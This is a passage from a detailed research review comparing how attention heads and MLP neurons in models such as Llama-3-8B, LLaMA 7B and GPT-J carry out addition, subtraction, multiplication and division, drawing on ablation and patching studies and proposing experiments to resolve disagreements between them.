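Some of the listed heads may also be unnecessary. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted Llama-3-8B so that the operands could reach the final position only in layers 15 and 16, and it still solved 99% of the subtractions. So subtraction can't depend much on L13H21, L13H22 or L14H12 to deliver operands. These heads may carry information about the operator, which the experiment preserved, or they may have only a small effect on the logits.

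### Why does multiplication need more heads?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that multiplication and division have more key heads because they are more complex. But multiplication takes the same inputs as addition, two operands and an operator. If heads only deliver these inputs and the MLPs do the calculating, a harder calculation should require more computation in the MLPs, not more heads.

The exponentiation result also counts against this explanation, because exponentiation is no simpler than multiplication yet had only five key heads. The evidence would be stronger if the problems were more varied, since few powers of small numbers have short answers and the model may have memorised them.

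Multiplication doesn't require many heads in principle. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) trained small transformers on multiplication and found that accuracy hardly improved beyond three heads. Separate heads handled different parts of the procedure, such as the carries. But the models wrote their answers one digit at a time, and did best when they started with the lowest digit. Llama-3-8B has to produce a product such as 372 in one step, so it can't spread the work over several digits in the same way.

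Most of the recent work on multiplication circuits uses specially trained models like these. For instance, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines how a transformer trained on multiplication represents carries. Studying a model that only multiplies can't show which heads multiplication shares with addition, and such a model may learn a method that a general language model never learns.

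The extra heads could also be redundant copies, with several heads each carrying part of the information about an operand. This does happen when GPT-J adds. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that recovering more than 80% of the effect of patching all 448 of the model's heads takes 20 of them. Some of these heads carry information about the operands, some about the sum, and some about both. But redundancy alone doesn't explain why addition can do without the extra heads in Llama-3-8B, because any spare heads that copy 68 should be available in additions too.

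One possible answer is that multiplication needs more precise information about its operands. Suppose the model represents 12 and 13 too similarly to separate them reliably. The candidates for 12 + 31 are then 43 and 44, which are close enough that neurons favouring a range of results would support both. The candidates for 12 × 31 are 372 and 403, so the same confusion could activate neurons for the wrong range. Extra heads that each add a little information about the operands would then help multiplication more than addition. None of these studies tests this idea directly, but researchers could test it by adding noise to the operands' representations and comparing how quickly each operation fails.

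The timing of the heads gives some support to the view that multiplication needs more information. Addition and subtraction use no heads after layer 16, by which point both operands have reached the final position. Multiplication uses five later heads: L17H24, L17H26, L18H16, L20H2 and L22H1. When Mamidanna and colleagues limited transfer to layers 15 and 16, their model also lost 29% of the multiplications, a larger share than for any other operation. Both results suggest that some multiplications depend on information that arrives at other layers, but neither shows what that information is. Nikankin and colleagues describe the attention patterns of only the three general heads, so it isn't clear whether the late heads attend to an operand, the operator or something else.

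Lower accuracy is a weaker explanation for multiplication's low faithfulness with few heads. Llama-3-8B answers 84% of multiplications correctly, compared with 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions and 92% of divisions, but Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuits only on problems that the model gets right. The model might still favour correct products by narrower margins than correct sums, but that alone would hardly lower faithfulness, because an answer just behind the top one still has a normalised logit close to 1. With few heads, the correct product must fall further behind than this.

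Part of the difference may also come from testing only problems with single-token answers. With operands from 0 to 300, every addition qualifies, as does every division except those by zero. Only about 6% of multiplications have a product of 1,000 or less, and these have much smaller operands than most. But the averages that replace the ablated heads' outputs come from all operand pairs in the range, so for multiplication they mostly reflect problems too large to test. This mismatch could lower multiplication's faithfulness and make extra heads appear necessary. Averaging only over problems with small operands would show how much of the difference remains.

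The choice of problems can't fully explain why more heads were found for multiplication, because Zhang and colleagues also found more in LLaMA2-7B with a different method. However, some of their addition templates contain no operator, such as "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172". If the comparison included these sentences, they would have diluted the measured effect of operator heads in addition, but that wouldn't explain why subtraction also had fewer key heads than multiplication.

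### The disagreement over division

Division has more key heads than addition in LLaMA2-7B, but it needs no more heads than addition in Llama-3-8B. The models might differ, but the studies also count different things. Zhang and colleagues counted every head with an effect above 5%, while Nikankin and colleagues counted how many heads were enough to keep faithfulness high. Both results could hold in the same model, because an operation could have 15 heads above the threshold and still work well with only the best six.

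Nikankin and colleagues used integer division, which drops the remainder, so 226 ÷ 68 is 3. The answer is 0 whenever the first operand is smaller than the second, which is true of about half the pairs in their range, and it is 1 for about another quarter. If they drew their divisions at random, a circuit could do well on most of them by comparing the sizes of the two operands. The six heads might be enough for that comparison but not for a division like 226 ÷ 17, where the answer is 13.

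Integer division also requires less precise information about the operands. The answer to 226 ÷ 68 stays at 3 for any first operand from 204 to 271. So if multiplication needs extra heads because small errors in its operands matter more, integer division should need fewer, as it does in Llama-3-8B. Small errors matter more in exact divisions, such as 8 ÷ 2. If Zhang and colleagues used mainly exact divisions, this could explain why division resembled multiplication in their results.

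Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) also had a narrow range of quotients in their later study of the same model, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They chose problems to make the answers as varied as possible but found only about 96 different answers for bare divisions, so they advise caution with their division results. To settle the disagreement about heads, researchers could apply both methods to one model, with exact divisions and a wide spread of quotients.

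### Other models

Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. Both models have a few key heads in the middle layers across the four operations. The similarity between the MLPs' input and the operands also rises in the middle layers, from about layer 13 to 18 in LLaMA2-13B and from layer 13 to 20 in Mistral-7B. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) compared the operations in the original Llama-7B by removing one head at a time.

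Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that a small set of heads in each model carried the operands and the operator to the final position, but they list the heads by operation only for Llama-3-8B. Separate lists for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J would be hard to interpret, because the models get only 4% and 9% of the subtraction problems right, respectively.

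Llama-3-70B would be a more useful comparison because its weak operation is division, with 73% of answers correct compared with 99% for multiplication. If a model needs more heads for operations it is worse at, division should have the largest circuit. If multiplication has the largest circuit again, low accuracy is unlikely to be the reason.

No published study seems to compare all four operations head by head in any model newer than Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) searched for arithmetic circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models. Their problems had three numbers and mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication, as in "2 * 1 + 3", so they identified one arithmetic circuit per model rather than one per operation. Naganna and colleagues separated all four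 operations in Llama-3-8B and two Llama 3.2 models, but they studied only neurons, not attention heads.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared addition with subtraction in Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts images as well as text. For each operation, they found 22 directions in the residual stream at the final position of layer 43 that largely control the answer. Swapping the state along these directions between two problems usually swapped the answers. When they applied one operation's directions to the other operation, with problems in the same format, the effect was on average 77% as large as with the second operation's own directions.

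In its late layers, where the answer is already present, Gemma4-12B represents the results of addition and subtraction in largely compatible ways. The two operations could still use either shared or separate heads in earlier layers.

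## What happens to each operation when one head is removed?

In LLaMA 7B, removing one attention head more than halves the model's accuracy on addition but hardly affects division, and removing another does the reverse. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) found both heads by removing all 1,024 heads one at a time (*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*). The result seems to conflict with the finding that the same three heads serve all four operations in Llama-3-8B.

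### Two heads with opposite effects

Yu and Ananiadou tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, with four wordings per operation and with numbers written both as digits and as words. The intact model answered 74.8% correctly. They then set all the parameters of one head to zero, ran the 1,600 problems again, and repeated this for every head. For 976 heads, overall accuracy fell by at most 2%. Only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more. These are the accuracies for those three and the next two:

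| Head removed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| L17H22 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| L15H9 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| L14H19 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| L15H23 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 43.8% |
| L16H1 | 91.6% | 79.1% | 56.9% | 47.1% |

The model loses 56% of its original accuracy on addition and 6% on division when L17H22 is removed. It loses 4% on addition and 73% on division when L14H19 is removed.

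Differences in how easily each operation is disrupted cannot explain the results for both L14H19 and L17H22. The L14H19 result alone would be weak evidence that division depends on a head of its own, because the intact model already gets almost half the divisions wrong and division may just be easy to disrupt. If that were the reason, removing any important head should harm division more than addition. However, removing L17H22 ruins addition, the operation the model is best at, and leaves division almost unchanged.

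Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. For example, one patient's brain injury might impair speech but not comprehension, while another patient shows the opposite pattern.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that addition and division have separate circuits. Suppose one head carries the last digits of the operands and another carries their rough size, whatever the operator. Removing the first head might ruin most sums but spare many quotients, while removing the second might harm quotients more than sums. Addition and division would then share both heads and differ only in how much they rely on each.

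The other heads in the table aren't simply specialists in one operation either. Removing L15H9 or L15H23 lowers accuracy on all four operations, so these two look like general heads, although removing L15H9 affects division most. Removing L16H1 lowers accuracy by 15 points on subtraction and 5 on addition, but does not lower it on multiplication.

The effect on subtraction also depends on how the question is worded. When the test used just one of the four wordings, removing L17H22 lowered accuracy on two-digit subtraction by 53% of its original value, compared with 23% across all four. For addition, the drops were 58% and 56%. L17H22 may therefore be about equally important to addition and subtraction in that wording, but much less important to subtraction in some of the others.

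### Do these heads store one-digit facts?

Yu and Ananiadou used that single wording to compare problems of different lengths. For each operation, they report how much accuracy its most important head accounts for, as a share of the original accuracy:

| Operation | Head removed | One-digit problems | Two-digit problems | Three-digit problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | L17H22 | 46.5% | 58.4% | 52.5% |
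| Subtraction | L17H22 | 62.2% | 52.6% | 56.9% |
| Multiplication | L20H18 | 6.8% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Division | L14H19 | 54.9% | 71.8% | 53.2% |

The losses are similar for problems of every length. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the heads store parameters for one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7, and that the model fails on longer problems because they rely on the same facts.

To test this, they divided the model's predictions into two types. LLaMA 7B writes one digit at a time, so it completes "15 + 32 =" by predicting a 4 and then a 7. Each of these needs only a one-digit sum, 1 + 3 or 5 + 2, and they call such predictions "memorize" cases. The first digit of 15 + 37 is a 5, because the units add up to more than nine and the model has to carry a one. They call this a "change-one" case. For multiplication and division, they simply counted the last digit as "memorize" and the earlier digits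 as "change-one". Removing the most important head for each operation lowered accuracy as follows:

| Operation | Loss on "memorize" cases | Loss on "change-one" cases |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| Subtraction | 49.8% | 65.5% |
| Multiplication | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Division | 63.6% | 75.2% |

The heads must do something that both types of prediction require, not only carrying, because removing them did not spare most of the "memorize" cases. In subtraction and division the "change-one" cases suffered somewhat more, so these heads may also contribute to borrowing or similar steps.

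But besides one-digit facts, both types require information about which digits to add. A head that delivers the operands to the final position would be equally necessary for problems of one, two and three digits, with or without a carry. Both explanations therefore predict the results in the last two tables.

The changes in later neurons also don't show whether L17H22 stores parameters for arithmetic or helps move the operands. For "3 + 5 =", Yu and Ananiadou found that several late MLP neurons whose output vectors favour "8" became much less active without L17H22. They concluded that the head stores parameters that activate these neurons, but the neurons would also become less active if the 3 and the 5 never reached them. They do describe an earlier stage in which lower attention layers move the operands to the final position, but removing L17H22 can't show that this stage is complete by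 layer 17.

How attention heads work makes delivery more plausible. A head adds up contributions from separate positions, so it can look up the sum of 3 and 5 only if they have already been combined at the position of "5" or a later one. This early combination seems unnecessary in Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped every position except the last from receiving information from other operands, and the model's accuracy on sums of three numbers didn't fall. LLaMA 7B could work differently, and a head can still respond to more than one operand through its attention weights.

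Stolfo and colleagues found more direct evidence in GPT-J, the other model that Yu and Ananiadou studied. Swapping the outputs of its attention layers between problems with the same result still had an effect, so these layers must carry some information about the operands.

Baeumel and colleagues found that separate groups of MLP neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds in addition and subtraction. This is another reason to doubt that there is a single store of one-digit facts, which would more naturally serve every digit position. But they didn't analyze attention heads, so they can't rule out that a head contributes the same facts to each group.

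Simple delivery also has a problem, because if L17H22 delivered the operands whatever the operator, multiplication and division should collapse along with addition, unless other heads could take over in those two operations. L17H22 may instead deliver operands mainly in addition and subtraction problems, an intermediate explanation that fits best. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in LLaMA2-7B, where heads that attend to the operands changed their output when "nothing" replaced the operator. Delivery can be selective in other ways too, since the units in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* fetch only operands that match certain numerical patterns.

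### Heads that deliver operands for some operations only

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a head of this intermediate kind in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They studied expressions with more than one operator, such as "(523 − 054) + 172 =". They changed operands or operators at random and used a gradient-based approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each connection between components affected the model's output. The top 1% of connections alone recovered an average of 85% of the full model's performance.

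They then sorted expressions with two operators into ten categories, from "two additions" to "two divisions", and compared the sets of important heads by IoU. Expressions that involved the same kind of operation tended to use the same heads, and the overlaps formed three blocks, one for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and one for division. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because an expression with an addition and a multiplication requires multiplying, as does one with two multiplications.

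Three of their examples show how different the heads can be:

| Head | What it attends to | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| L0H4 | Keywords in the instruction before the problem | All ten categories |
| L16H17 | Operators and operands in multiplications, from positions within the expression | Mostly expressions with multiplication, then those with division |
| L32H17 | Operands, from the final position | Expressions with addition and subtraction; its effect is zero or negative with multiplication and division |

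L32H17 is the head most relevant to the question about L17H22. In the expression $(X_1 - X_2) + (X_3 - X_4)$, it attends from the final position to $X_2$ and $X_4$, the numbers being subtracted. It therefore seems to deliver operands, as a general head would, but only for some operations, so a head can be specific to addition and subtraction without storing facts about them.

Li and colleagues also tested groups of heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from a different expression. They then tried to recover the final result by inserting the model's state at the last position into a run on "0 + (0 − 0) =". With every head intact, this worked in 81% of cases. Replacing the outputs of the 16 heads that most affected the MLP in layer 33 reduced this to 27% and made the results of the two subtractions inside the brackets harder to recover. Replacing the outputs of the 16 that most affected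 the MLP in layer 36 reduced recovery of the final result to 26% but left the two inner results recoverable, so different heads support different steps of the same calculation.

These replacement experiments used only addition and subtraction, because the model was too inaccurate on equally long expressions with multiplication or division. The evidence that some heads serve only one kind of operation therefore comes from estimated effects. Li and colleagues say this specialisation distinguishes mixed expressions from simple arithmetic, but Yu and Ananiadou's results suggest that it also occurs in problems with two operands.

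### Why is there no essential head for multiplication?

No head in LLaMA 7B affects multiplication nearly as much as L17H22 affects addition. Low starting accuracy can't fully explain this, because the model answers 93.0% of one-digit multiplications correctly and removing L20H18 only reduces this to 86.7%. Three-digit multiplication seems to rely more on another head, L3H5, whose removal lowers accuracy from 32.8% to 25.9%.

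Yu and Ananiadou leave the explanation to future work. Most likely, many heads each contribute a little. If an operation uses 20 heads, as multiplication does in the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B, removing one may have very little effect. An operation that depends on six heads has fewer left to compensate for the loss.

Mamidanna and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that multiplication uses information from more places. When only two layers could move operands to the final position, the model still solved 50% of the multiplications it had previously got right, compared with 77% of additions, 78% of divisions and 89% of subtractions.

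The small effects for multiplication are also harder to distinguish from chance. If the 1,600 problems were divided equally, each operation had 400, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Testing the same problems before and after removal is more precise, but removing a few of the 1,024 heads could still lower accuracy several points by chance. L20H18 is a better candidate than most because removing it had an effect at all three problem lengths.

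### A different pattern in GPT-J

In GPT-J, addition and subtraction don't go together as they do in LLaMA 7B. These are the five heads whose removal most reduced overall accuracy:

| Head removed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% | 51.5% |
| L7H0 | 95.0% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| L13H9 | 94.0% | 41.8% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| L0H11 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 45.6% |
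| L15H6 | 95.0% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 46.7% |
| L14H14 | 97.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 34.4% |

Removing L13H9 nearly halves accuracy on subtraction but lowers it by only 3 points on addition. Removing L14H14 lowers accuracy on division and hardly affects the other operations. These two heads form another double dissociation, between subtraction and division.

The accuracies for addition and multiplication are all whole percentages, which suggests that each operation was tested on about 100 problems. A difference of one or two points therefore means little, but the 37-point loss on subtraction is far too large to be noise.

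Removing any one of the five heads lowers performance on addition by no more than 3 points. Addition must still depend on attention, because the operands can't reach the final position without it. Many heads probably share the work, as seems to happen for multiplication in LLaMA 7B and as *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found for addition in GPT-J. So an operation that relies heavily on one head in one model may be spread over many heads in another.

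Removing either L7H0 or L0H11 harms subtraction, multiplication and division but not addition. These heads may be specific to those three operations, or they may be general heads that other heads can replace during addition, perhaps because the model has learned addition so well. The same doubt applies to L13H9, because addition may normally use it but have a backup that subtraction lacks.

The one-digit account is also harder to apply to GPT-J, which has a single token for numbers such as 47. It never has to predict the 4 and the 7 separately, so it might not break the sum into one-digit steps.

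### Can general and specialised heads both exist?

The studies conflict less than they first appear to. L15H9 and L15H23 matter to all four operations in LLaMA 7B, and the circuits for Llama-3-8B include heads that only some operations need. Both models thus seem to have some heads that all four operations share and others that only some use. It is still unclear why removing any single head from LLaMA 7B doesn't make all four operations fail, as it should if one head delivered the first operand in every problem.

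The disagreement may come partly from how the models tokenize numbers. Llama-3-8B has a single token for "68", so one head can fetch the whole operand from one position. LLaMA 7B splits it into 6 and 8, so a problem with two such operands has four digit tokens, and several heads could more easily share the work of fetching them. But LLaMA2-7B also splits numbers into digits, and Zhang and colleagues found heads there that attend to the operands in all four operations. Unless these two closely related models differ a good deal, the studies' methods must also contribute to the disagreement.

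Yu and Ananiadou zero a head's parameters, which removes its output at every position. Nikankin and colleagues use patching, which replaces the output at one position at a time with values from another arithmetic problem. Yu and Ananiadou warn that zeroing, adding noise and replacing outputs may give different results.

Zeroing a head could therefore exaggerate its importance, but it is less likely to have produced the opposite effects of L17H22 and L14H19. A general disturbance would be unlikely to make the model lose 73% of its accuracy on division but only 1% on subtraction.

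The two studies also measure success differently. Yu and Ananiadou use accuracy, while Nikankin and colleagues use the correct answer's normalised logit, which can stay near 1 even when a wrong answer has a higher logit. Llama-3-8B might therefore have a head like L14H19 that is missing from the list because removing it changes the top answer without lowering the correct answer's logit much.

A head's direct effect on the logits can differ from the effect of removing it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematical problems such as determinants. In the Phi model it tested, one head, L36H33, had a larger direct effect on the logits than any MLP layer, but removing it had almost no effect. In Gemma, some late heads had no direct effect on the logits, but removing them changed the model's preference between signs because later MLPs used their output.

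Removing heads one at a time also makes a general head look specialised if only some operations have a backup for it. Nikankin and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for a sufficient set of heads while ablating all the others, including any backups among them. But this search can leave out heads that the intact model normally uses.

Attention heads seem to overlap in this way on other tasks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads that help language models tell the meanings of an ambiguous word apart. In a model with 410 million parameters, this lowered average performance across layers only slightly and did not lower the performance of the best layer. The paper suggests that the functions of individual heads may overlap.

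The evidence suggests that a few heads deliver operands in most or all operations, and that some operations depend on particular heads much more than others do. It gives less support to the idea that each operation has its own head that stores its facts. But no study has yet compared the methods on the same heads, so LLaMA 7B may really be more specialised than Llama-3-8B. A comparison would also need to use the same problems, even within one model, because GPT-J gets 79% of subtractions right in Yu and Ananiadou's test, 36% in Mamidanna and colleagues' and 9% in Nikankin and colleagues'.

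### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could remove each head of Llama-3-8B in turn, as Yu and Ananiadou did with LLaMA 7B, and test all four operations each time. They should use both zero and mean ablation on the same problems, and record accuracy and the gap between the correct answer's logit and the next-highest logit. They could match the operations by this gap before removing any heads, so that they don't mistake a fragile operation for a specialised one.

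If removing L2H2, L15H13 or L16H21 harms all four operations and no heads have opposite effects, the two models differ. If zero ablation reveals pairs like L17H22 and L14H19 but mean ablation doesn't, the choice of ablation method explains much of the disagreement. If both kinds of ablation reveal such pairs, Llama-3-8B has specialised heads that the search for small circuits missed.

Researchers would also have to remove heads in growing groups, because backup heads can take over when one is removed. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a task in which a model infers an abstract rule, ranking the heads by patching and then ablating them in that order. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero, whereas in the control condition it did so only after almost all heads had been removed. Ranking heads by their effect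 on addition, removing them cumulatively in that order and testing division at every step would show whether division survives only because of a backup.

A further test could determine whether L17H22 delivers operands or carries the answer. The prompts "12 + 34 =" and "22 + 24 =" both have the answer 46. In the first prompt, researchers can replace only the part of the head's output that comes from the first operand's digits, using the matching part from the second prompt. If L17H22 delivers that operand, the model's answer should shift from 46 towards 56 (22 + 34). If the head carries only the answer, the model's answer should not change. Running the same test on "12 × 34 =" would show whether L17H22 stops delivering operands when the operator changes.

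## Do the four operations use the same neurons to produce the result?

The four operations partly use the same neurons. In Llama-3-8B, any two of them share at least half of their most important late neurons, and possibly about 70%, whereas random sets of the same size would share 1.4%. This rules out four separate sets of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues, who measured the overlap, report it only for pairs of operations, so it doesn't show how many neurons serve all four. Later studies of the model don't settle the question either, because none of them removed the neurons found for one operation and then tested another.

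### From 14,336 neurons to 200

Nikankin and colleagues patched single neurons at the final position the same way they patched heads, and averaged each neuron's effect over prompts with the same operator. Very few neurons in each middle or late layer had a large effect.

For each operation, they then ranked the neurons in each layer from layer 16 onward and mean-ablated all but the highest-ranked ones. Keeping 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer was enough for high faithfulness, so each operation's set has 3,200 neurons across 16 layers.

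### What does an overlap of 54% mean?

The average IoU between two operations' sets is 54%, which Nikankin and colleagues call relatively low. Their paper includes a heat map with a value for every pair. The last two columns below convert these values into the share of each set that the other set also contains, depending on what the heat map measures:

| Pair of operations | Value in the heat map | Share of each set, if the value is an IoU | Share of each set, if the value is a simple fraction |
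|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 55.8% | 72% | 56% |
| Multiplication and division | 55.8% | 72% | 56% |
| Subtraction and division | 53.3% | 70% | 53% |
| Subtraction and multiplication | 53.0% | 69% | 53% |
| Addition and multiplication | 52.6% | 69% | 53% |
| Addition and division | 52.3% | 69% | 52% |

The six values average 53.8%, so the 54% excludes each set's 100% overlap with itself, which would have raised the average to 65%.

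Nikankin and colleagues call the values IoU in the caption, but the title above the map, "Neuron Intersection Across Operators", could refer to a simple fraction. A simple fraction fits their main text better, because they write there that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique, which is close to the 46% that would remain if 54% were shared. If the values were true IoUs, 72% of addition's neurons would also be in subtraction's set, so at most 28% could be unique to addition.

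"Unique" may mean that 45% of addition's neurons are in no other operation's set. Addition would then share about 55% of its neurons with the other three operations combined. It shares 52% to 56% with each of them individually, so the shared neurons would have to be nearly the same each time. Roughly 1,600 neurons would serve all four operations, each operation would have another 1,400 or so of its own, and hardly any would serve just two or three.

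If "unique" only means absent from one other operation's set, the data don't necessarily imply a core of general neurons shared by all four operations. If the pairwise values are simple fractions, there could be anywhere from zero to about 1,700 general neurons. If they are intersection-over-union (IoU) scores, there must be at least 300. These bounds are calculated from the published percentages, and Nikankin and colleagues could find the exact number by intersecting all four sets.

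The two pairs of inverse operations share the most neurons, but their overlap is only 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the other pairs, and the heat map gives no margins of error. The overlap varies much less from pair to pair than it does for the same model's head circuits, where the IoU ranged from 0.18 to 0.50, partly because multiplication's circuit was much larger.

### How much overlap should one expect?

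Random sets are a weak baseline. Two random sets of 200 neurons per layer would share about three neurons per layer, or 45 in total, while the real sets share at least 1,700.

Comparing the neuron lists from two samples of additions would be more useful, but Nikankin and colleagues don't report this. Many of these neurons respond only to certain numbers, so even two lists for the same operation would differ. If these two lists shared 75% of their neurons, an overlap of 54% or 70% between addition and subtraction would be hard to attribute to the operator, but if they shared 95%, the operator would clearly matter.

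The operations also differ in their typical answers, which are far smaller in integer division than in addition. Researchers could separate the influence of the operator from that of the answer by using problems with the same answer, such as 90 + 68, 226 − 68, 79 × 2 and 316 ÷ 2, which all equal 158. If the sets of neurons differed just as much on these problems, the difference would have to come from the operator or the operands.

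The fixed quota of 200 neurons per layer may also lower the overlap. If only 50 neurons in a layer matter to division, the other 150 on the list have tiny effects, and their order is mostly noise. Naganna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared lists for the same operation written as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. The three lists overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap declined as they added more.

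Baeumel and colleagues found very different figures for addition and subtraction in the same model. They selected the top 100 neurons per layer for each digit position and found an average overlap of 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. The overlap expected by chance is 0.7%. They conclude that addition and subtraction rely on mostly different neurons.

However, they ranked neurons by Fisher score, which is high if a neuron's activation is similar for problems with the same digits in a given position and different for other problems. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both involve 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron that responds to any result ending in 8 can't distinguish 7 + 1 from 6 + 2, so it may score lower than one that responds to particular operand digits. Yet it could be very important to the answer in both operations, which patching would detect but the Fisher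 score might not.

The top 100 neurons are also only a small part of the groups that Baeumel and colleagues describe. For addition, the neurons above their thresholds make up 60.3% of a layer on average. If the groups for subtraction are about as large, the two operations must share at least a third of these neurons, because two sets that each cover 60% of a layer overlap in at least 20% of it.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether each digit's group of neurons affects the answer. They replaced the activations of one group with those from another problem with the same operator and left the other neurons unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the hundreds group changed the answer to the one with the new hundreds digit in 68.5% of additions and 51% of subtractions. Swapping the units group changed the units digit in the same way in 51% of additions and 49% of subtractions. But they tested the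 addition groups only on additions and the subtraction groups only on subtractions, so the experiment can't show whether a group found for one operation also controls that digit in the other.

### Choosing neurons for one problem at a time

A set averaged over 100 problems can hide which neurons the model needs for any one of them. Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons separately for each problem in LLaMA 7B, with a method they call comparative neuron analysis. Running the model again for each of its 11,008 neurons per layer would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance from a single run:

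$$I_n = \log p(w \mid \mathbf{h} + a_n\mathbf{v}_n) - \log p(w \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the state just before the MLP adds its output, $a_n\mathbf{v}_n$ is what neuron $n$ adds to it, and $w$ is the token the model finally predicts. The probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix directly to the state at that layer. The score therefore measures how much the neuron directly raises the probability of $w$, excluding any effect through later neurons.

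They computed the score in the intact model and again after removing one of the important attention heads, and ranked neurons by how far it fell. For addition and subtraction they removed L17H22. Three of the highest-ranked neurons for "3+5=" were:

| Neuron | Importance, intact → without L17H22 | Activation, intact → without L17H22 | Some of the tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, neuron 3696 | 0.82 → 0.13 | 6.21 → 0.95 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht |
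| Layer 25, neuron 7164 | 0.31 → 0.07 | 8.44 → 2.08 | six, eight, acht, Four, twelve |
| Layer 19, neuron 5769 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 3.79 → 1.28 | eight, VIII, 8, III, huit |

The earlier neurons also seem to activate the later ones. The output vector of the layer 19 neuron closely matches the input patterns of the other two, and the layer 25 neuron's output matches the input pattern of the one in layer 28. Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, removing the lowest of the top 99 neurons reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%.

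A neuron that favours "8" in several languages and in Roman numerals could plausibly contribute to 9 − 1 and 2 × 4 as well as 3 + 5. Yu and Ananiadou don't report whether it does. What they tested is how well a few neurons per problem account for the answer. They removed the top-ranked neurons for each problem, then separately kept those and removed all the other late ones. For division they repeated the analysis with L14H19, the head that matters most to that operation. The losses below are shares of the original accuracy on one-digit problems:

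| Neurons chosen per problem | Addition and subtraction: removed | Addition and subtraction: only these kept | Division: removed | Division: only these kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% | 84.6% | 48.7% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% | 82.1% | 51.3% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 74.4% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

For addition and subtraction, 99 of the roughly 165,000 neurons in layers 17 to 31 are enough on each problem to preserve almost all of the accuracy. For division, 99 neurons preserve only about half of it. The division percentages are all close to multiples of 1/39, so there were probably just 39 test problems, but the difference between 3.9% and 48.7% is too large to be noise.

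It could mean that division uses more neurons. But the ranking favours neurons that depend on one particular head, so it would miss any that support the quotient but get their input from other heads. Ranking division's neurons by $I_n$ in the intact model alone would avoid this.

Yu and Ananiadou removed attention head L13H9 in GPT-J and found weaker effects for subtraction. Removing the top 99 neurons reduced accuracy by 58.4%, and keeping only those neurons reduced it by 37.5%. So even subtraction doesn't depend on so few neurons in every model.

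None of these experiments measures how many neurons the operations share. The 99 neurons for 3 + 5 and the 99 for 9 − 1 could overlap almost completely or not at all, and the results would look the same.

### Removing the same early neurons from addition and division

Yu and Ananiadou removed the same sets of early-layer neurons when testing different operations. They chose these neurons without running any arithmetic problems. For each neuron in layers 0 to 15, they calculated what its output vector would become after passing through the attention layers up to 16, and found the 50 tokens this transformed vector would promote most. They selected the neuron if enough of these tokens were related to numbers or operations.

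Requiring three such tokens selected 510 neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy by 43.4% on one-digit additions and subtractions and by 25.7% on divisions. Requiring only one selected 10,426 neurons, about 6% of those in the early layers, and removing them lowered accuracy by 68.4% on additions and subtractions and by 82.1% on divisions. Removing random neurons did far less harm. Removing 1,953 lowered accuracy by 2.6% in addition and subtraction, and removing 10,426 lowered it by 5.1% in division.

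The late neurons should be tested in the same way. This test shows that addition, subtraction and division all depend on these early sets, although each operation could depend on different neurons within a set. These early neurons mostly concern the input, because information about the operands hasn't yet reached the final position in the earliest of these layers.

Some sharing at this stage is unavoidable. The operator comes after the first operand, "226", so no neuron's activation there can depend on it. Attention could carry the operator to the second operand, "68", but Nikankin and colleagues found no heads in Llama-3-8B that move information between the operands and the operator before the first MLP. The neurons in that MLP therefore respond to "68" in the same way whatever the operation, and about 1% of them are enough for high faithfulness. Different operations can still use different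 features from these neurons later.

### Pruning all but 5% of the late neurons

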